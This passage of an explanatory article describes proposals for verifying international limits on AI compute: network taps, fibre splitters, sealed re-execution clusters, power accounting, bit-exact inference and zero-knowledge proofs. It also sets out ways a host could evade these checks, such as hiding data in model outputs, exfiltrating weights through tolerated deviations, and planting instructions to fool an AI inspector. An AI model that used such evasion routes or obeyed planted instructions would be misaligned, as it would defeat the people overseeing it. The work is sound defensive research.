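But the inspector has to trust the firmware that takes the snapshots. The chip must refuse any firmware that doesn't take them, and the chipmaker must never sign such firmware. Shavit acknowledges that a chipmaker working with the host could build in a way to switch the logging off. For an in-house accelerator, the host is the chipmaker, so the scheme has the same weakness as attestation. Scher and Thiergart point out that both sides would also need confidence that none of the many companies in the supply chain had put a backdoor into the isolated cluster's chips. Building that confidence might take years of collaboration.

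### Recording traffic outside the chip

Cankaya's draft design for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) moves the recording off the chip by using network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable. Cankaya would divide the data centre into pods of a few hundred accelerators and tap the cables connecting each pod to the outside, rather than the extremely fast links between individual chips. The 10,000 accelerators in the example might form 40 pods of 250.

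Suppose a pod runs a language model that answers a customer's question. The check would go as follows:

1. The tap copies everything that enters or leaves the pod, including the question and the answer.
2. It cuts this stream into slices and computes a fingerprint of each. It does not interpret the data, so its circuits can be very simple.
3. The inspector receives only the fingerprints. They serve as commitments, because the host can no longer alter the data without changing its fingerprint.
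4. The host keeps the data and a list of which slices belong to which task.
5. Later, the inspector picks fingerprints at random. The host must feed the matching data into a sealed cluster inside the data centre, together with the model and its settings.
6. The cluster checks the data against the fingerprints. It then re-executes the task, running the model on the same question to see whether it gives the recorded answer, and checks the task against the agreement's rules.
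7. If the machines in the cluster agree, a short result leaves the building.

If the host can't produce the data, or the data doesn't match its fingerprint, the host fails the audit. If re-execution gives a different answer, the host may have lied or a machine may have malfunctioned, so the two sides investigate. If the machines in the cluster disagree, the two sides also investigate, and no result leaves the cluster in the meantime. A fault can leak one bit of information to the inspector, so the parties would set a limit on how many faults they accept before suspecting a trick.

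The inspector can also recheck old fingerprints with better software as long as the host has to keep the data, so a cheating host would have to fool future tests as well as current ones.

### No chip that both sides must trust

Cankaya advises researchers to stop trying to build a complex processor that rival states can both trust. In the MIRI design, each side relies on its own processors, and both have to inspect only parts that contain no digital electronics. The most important is the fibre splitter. In its simplest form, it is two glass fibres fused together so that light entering one leaves through both, and an engineer with a microscope can check that it contains nothing else.

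The splitters let each side monitor the other's equipment. The inspector supplies the tap, and a splitter gives the host a copy of everything the tap sends out. The host computes the fingerprints from its own data and confirms that the tap has sent nothing else. The inspector could still have built the tap to hide a message in the timing or wavelength of its light pulses, so a host device converts the light into an electrical signal and then into new light pulses, timed independently of the originals. To let the inspector check that this device hasn't altered the fingerprints, another splitter returns a copy of the device's output to the tap, which compares that copy with the fingerprints it sent.

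The sealed cluster has at least three sets of machines from different supply chains, provided by the host, the inspector and a third party. They all receive the same data, and nothing leaves the cluster until their results match. A backdoor in the inspector's machines would be of little use for stealing secrets, because the host controls the cluster's output.

Re-running a large model requires fast chips, which are too complex for either side to check fully. Each party would therefore pair a fast, untrusted AI chip with a simple device it trusts. The device gives the chip the inputs but withholds the recorded answer, so a compromised chip can't fake a match and has to do the calculation. This removes much of the difficulty that Scher and Thiergart describe, because nobody has to trust the AI chips in the cluster.

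A simplified version of the design is called "Glass Perimeter" because only light and glass connect the two sides' equipment. It fingerprints each answer separately, which is easier to explain. Cankaya's taps instead fingerprint arbitrary slices of the stream, because finding where each answer ends would require more complicated circuits.

Both versions depend on guards, cameras and sensors to ensure nobody runs a cable that bypasses the taps. Cankaya doesn't expect tamper-evident seals alone to stop a state.

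### The covert adversary

Random audits can deter a covert adversary, which, as mentioned earlier, cheats only if it expects to stay hidden. Such a host stays honest if

*p* × *C* > *G*

where *p* is the probability of detection, *C* the cost of being found out and *G* the gain from cheating. If cheating would be worth $1 billion to the host and exposure would cost it $5 billion, any detection probability above 20% is enough. In practice nobody knows these figures, and a state that plans to leave the agreement soon has little to lose from exposure.

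For a host that does fear exposure, modest audits go a long way. Suppose 0.1% of the recorded workloads break the rules and the inspector audits 5,000 random records. By the formula used earlier for sampling chips, the probability of finding at least one violation is

1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 99.3%

This holds whether the host has a million records or a trillion. If 0.001% of the workloads break the rules, one audit has a 5% chance of finding a violation, but 60 daily audits together have a 95% chance.

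The calculation assumes that the cluster recognises a violation when it examines one. Checking whether a model is on an approved list is easy, but deciding whether an answer helped someone plan a forbidden cyberattack takes judgement. Cankaya suggests using AI inspectors inside the cluster and describes one built by Hausenloy and Li. It used the language model Claude to judge, from readings such as power and memory use, whether a machine was training a model or running one. A host could try to fool such an inspector by planting instructions for it in the records.

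A host whose record fails an audit will also blame a software error. If that excuse is believable, the audits lose much of their deterrent effect, but an agreement that treats every error as cheating won't last long. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to find out in advance which errors are common and to agree on how to investigate the rest.

### Work that nobody recorded

The inspector can't find a workload that left no record, however many records she audits. The accelerators in a pod could process customers' queries for half the day and do forbidden work for the other half. If no data from the forbidden work crosses a tap, that work produces no fingerprints.

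The host will eventually want to get the results out, though, and the taps make that hard. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway that removes places where the host could hide messages in network traffic. Packets carry many technical fields besides their contents, and the gateway overwrites these so the host can't use them to hide messages. Some fields have to be random for security, and whoever chose the random numbers could hide a message in them. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two so that neither side controls the result. The gateway also sends packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries as little information as possible.

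The biggest remaining place to hide data is the model's own output. Language models choose their words partly at random, and re-execution has to tolerate small deviations if it can't reproduce the original calculation exactly. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a host could use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. At 2,000 tokens a second per GPU, a data centre with 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every GPU is answering questions and the host controls all the answers. Under the same assumptions, the 10,000 accelerators in the example could leak 2 megabits a second and would need about 46 days to leak the same model.

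A secret training run spread over several pods would be much harder, because the chips have to keep exchanging results. One pod of 250 accelerators would need ten years to do the forbidden run from the earlier example alone. If the host split the run across pods, each pod could send out only about 50 kilobits of hidden data a second, so sending one terabyte once would take five years. Unless the host found a way to train with very little communication, the taps would make the run impractical even if nobody noticed the hidden work.

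This protection depends on keeping the pods separate. If the agreement allows some large training runs, the host needs fast connections between many more accelerators. Cankaya writes that the monitored area might then have to include the whole cluster, or the taps would have to handle the much faster internal links. If a single tapped area contained all 10,000 accelerators, the host could still use them together for secret training.

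Very short messages would still get through. The host could send one by cutting off an answer at a chosen word and blaming a broken GPU. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could leak about a kilobit a day from 200,000 GPUs, far too little to transmit a model but enough for the answer to a specific question. Their gateway doesn't limit hidden messages sent into the data centre, and it can't stop signals that bypass it by radio or through the power supply.

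### Power meters and compute accounting

Unrecorded work still uses electricity. Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting, in which the inspector compares the declared work with an estimate of how much the chips computed, based on power meters or other sensors. Re-running random samples of the declared work shows whether the declarations are accurate.

As a simple example, suppose each accelerator draws 100 watts when idle and 700 watts at full load, and the records account for 16 hours of full load a day. The 10,000 accelerators should then use

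10,000 × (16 × 0.7 + 8 × 0.1) = 120,000 kilowatt-hours

If the meters show 132,000 kilowatt-hours, 12,000 are unexplained. A chip uses 0.6 kilowatt-hours more in an hour at full load than in an idle hour, so the difference could represent 20,000 chip-hours of unrecorded work, or 833 accelerators running at full load all day. The forbidden training run would take about three years at that rate.

The estimate doesn't have to be very precise. If it could be wrong by 5%, the host could hide 10,000 chip-hours a day, and at that rate the run would take six years. Baker and colleagues think small violations could go undetected within such margins, but the violations that matter most to an agreement on large-scale AI are large.

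A more serious problem is that the expected power use comes from the chip's specifications. Suppose the host declares that its accelerators do 400 trillion operations a second when they do 800 trillion. Work declared to take 16 hours a day takes eight, and the host can use the other eight for forbidden training. The meters show 16 hours of full load, as declared. The host gains 80,000 chip-hours a day and could finish the forbidden run in nine months.

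Inefficient software could serve the same purpose. A host might declare a slow version of a program, run a fast one and use the time it saves. Baker and colleagues list as an open problem how to calculate how efficiently a given workload could run on a cluster, and how much power it should use, from the cluster's specifications.

The inspector therefore has to know the accelerator's actual speed, its memory and how its power use changes with the workload. Her government can measure these on commercial GPUs, but for an in-house accelerator she would need tests on site and perhaps the laboratory count of multipliers described earlier. Devices outside the chip still leave some design inspection necessary, but only to establish a few important numbers.

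Cankaya also suggests that the inspector could fill all of a pod's memory with random data, leaving no room for a hidden model, and then demand random pieces of the data back within a strict time limit. Filling the working memory would take tens of minutes, and filling the storage drives hours. But an undeclared memory chip could still hold the model, and Cankaya knows of no experiment that has used response times over a network to tell one server's memory from another's.

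### Getting the same answer twice

The variation that lets a host hide messages in a model's output comes largely from rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order depends on the chip, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip processes together.

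Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that differences in results between runs of the same AI computation are mostly predictable. Repeated runs gave results identical to the last bit when the GPU model, software, number format and division of work between chips stayed the same, even on different GPUs of that model. The only random differences came from a few programs that add numbers in whatever order they arrive.

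*Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports a similar pattern for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers. Repeated runs gave identical results, but changing the batch size shifted them by about one ten-millionth in a precise number format and one ten-thousandth in a coarser one. With one method of compressing the numbers, results changed by up to 0.03 depending on the other inputs in the batch. For such software, the host would have to keep the whole batch, not just a record of its size.

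Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates a GPU's rounding on ordinary processors. For a language model with four billion parameters, the program correctly predicted every bit of the intermediate results in one type of block on Nvidia's A100, L40, L40S and H100 GPUs. In a test of the more complicated attention block, it matched all 71 million values. An inspector could therefore rerun a recorded computation exactly without owning the same GPU.

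The cost would be small. With 100 billion active parameters and 6,000 tokens per record, re-executing 5,000 records takes about

2 × 10¹¹ × 6,000 × 5,000 = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations

Based on Cankaya's figures for a fast server processor, about five such processors could do this in a day. Imitating the GPU's rounding would take at least ten times as much work, so the inspector would need at least 40 or 50 processors.

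These results cover running a model, not training one, and training software more often adds numbers in the order they arrive. Cankaya notes that developers can avoid this and that some already do. But exact re-execution has not yet been shown to work for training, which is what the agreement in the example restricts.

This method also requires some knowledge of the design. To imitate a chip, the program has to add numbers in the same order as the chip's circuits. The A100, for instance, adds eight products at a time to a running total. Researchers worked out such details by feeding test numbers into GPUs, and Cankaya recorded a GPU's output for every possible 32-bit input to one function, which filled a four-gigabyte table. For an in-house accelerator, the host would have to disclose these details or let the inspector run similar tests. The details reveal something about the arithmetic units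 but are a tiny part of the netlist.

The host could avoid disclosing even the details of its chips' arithmetic by providing some of its own accelerators for the sealed cluster. A simple trusted device would withhold the recorded answers. However, cross-checks between machines work only if the machines don't share flaws, and these accelerators would all come from the host. An independent check on different hardware requires the details of the arithmetic.

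### The cost of zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the sealed cluster. The host would prove that the model whose weights it has committed to produced the recorded answer, and the inspector would learn nothing else about the weights. She would check the proof on her own computer, so none of her machines would handle the host's secrets. The proof concerns the mathematics of the calculation, so in principle she wouldn't need to know which chip performed it.

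Producing such proofs takes a lot of computation, but the inspector needs them only for a sample. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 5,000 proofs a day would require about 47 GPUs, roughly 0.5% of the number in the example data centre. Cankaya estimates that proofs for a model 100 times larger would take ten times as much computation, which would require about 465 GPUs. That is an extrapolation far beyond the models zkLLM has handled, and longer texts would require more computation.

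Rounding is a problem here too, because the proofs work with whole numbers and the answer they prove can differ slightly from the chip's. A proof could imitate the chip's rounding, but then the details of its arithmetic would matter again, and nobody yet knows how much computation this would add. Standard proof systems also reveal the model's architecture, such as its number of layers. Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a second option, to adopt if they become efficient and complete enough. Like audits in a sealed cluster, they prove nothing about work that the host never recorded.

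### What engineers have built so far

The individual parts are more advanced than the whole system. Cankaya points out that the Frankfurt stock exchange already uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic. Researchers at Rice University used a programmable network switch to build a gateway that removes hidden messages from packets. Cankaya thinks a treaty would need a version with fixed circuits, which are harder to tamper with, but nobody has built one.

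Cankaya and colleagues have only simulated the gateway they designed. The simulation, a Python program, handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, about 2,500 times as much. Dedicated hardware would be far faster, and they expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device within a few months.

Amodo Design, an engineering company, has compared different kinds of network tap and run first tests of memory wiping, according to Cankaya. It is also investigating whether simple splitters work on the fastest links inside a data centre. If they do, inspectors could sample the data that chips exchange during training, which taps around the pods would not capture.

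### How this compares with RAND's layers

Baker and colleagues' RAND paper describes six layers of verification. One uses features inside the chip, two use devices outside it (network taps and sensors), and three rely on people. They want each layer to verify compliance by itself, so that a host would have to defeat all six. Cankaya's design makes network taps the main source of evidence and adds other checks to cover what the taps miss.

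The two proposals also differ in which hardware both sides must trust. The RAND taps, which read the data passing between chips, are devices that both sides have vetted. Cankaya's proposal lets each side distrust the other's processors and requires them to agree only on simple optical parts. This seems more realistic for rival states, because nuclear researchers have long tried and failed to build electronics that both sides would accept.

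| Approach | Evidence | What both sides must trust | What the inspector must know about the chip | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Fingerprints of weights in the chip's memory | Firmware on the chip and a shared cluster | How its firmware and security circuits work | The chipmaker may help the host cheat |
| Cankaya (MIRI) | Fingerprints of traffic around each pod | Optical parts and physical security | Its arithmetic, if other hardware re-executes the work | Work that never crosses a tap |
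| Baker and colleagues, network taps | Data passing between chips | Jointly vetted taps and a secured cluster | How it exchanges data and instructions | No proven way to show that the data fit only the declared work |
| Baker and colleagues, sensors | Power use and re-executed samples | Sensors and a secured cluster | Its speed, efficiency and power use | Small violations and false specifications |

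### Hidden data centres

All these devices monitor only data centres the inspector knows about. Cankaya and colleagues explicitly leave undeclared ones out of their design. A host could put taps and meters on its 10,000 declared accelerators, pass every audit and train the forbidden model on 5,000 undeclared ones in six months. At 700 watts each, the undeclared accelerators would draw 3.5 megawatts before cooling, which might not stand out in an industrial area.

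Shavit proposes a directory of every AI chip and its owner. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, the range suited to efficient AI training. Observers would count the chips at these factories and track them to their owners, and random inspections would later check that the directory is still correct. Other states could detect a new factory by tracking the machines that print chips. But the industry is likely to resist observers in its factories.

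Baker and colleagues would also rely on intelligence agencies, interviews with staff and protected channels for whistleblowers. These need little new technology, so states could start using them soon. How well they work depends on how many people know about the hidden site and how loyal those people are. A data centre with 5,000 accelerators needs builders, electricians and engineers, but a government that can keep a weapons laboratory secret may be able to hide a data centre too.

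A directory started today would also miss many chips already in use. Hundreds of thousands had been sold by 2023, and Shavit notes that governments may be unable to locate many of them. These chips will matter less as they age. Until then, the more chips are unaccounted for, the less an inspector can rule out, however good the equipment at declared sites is.
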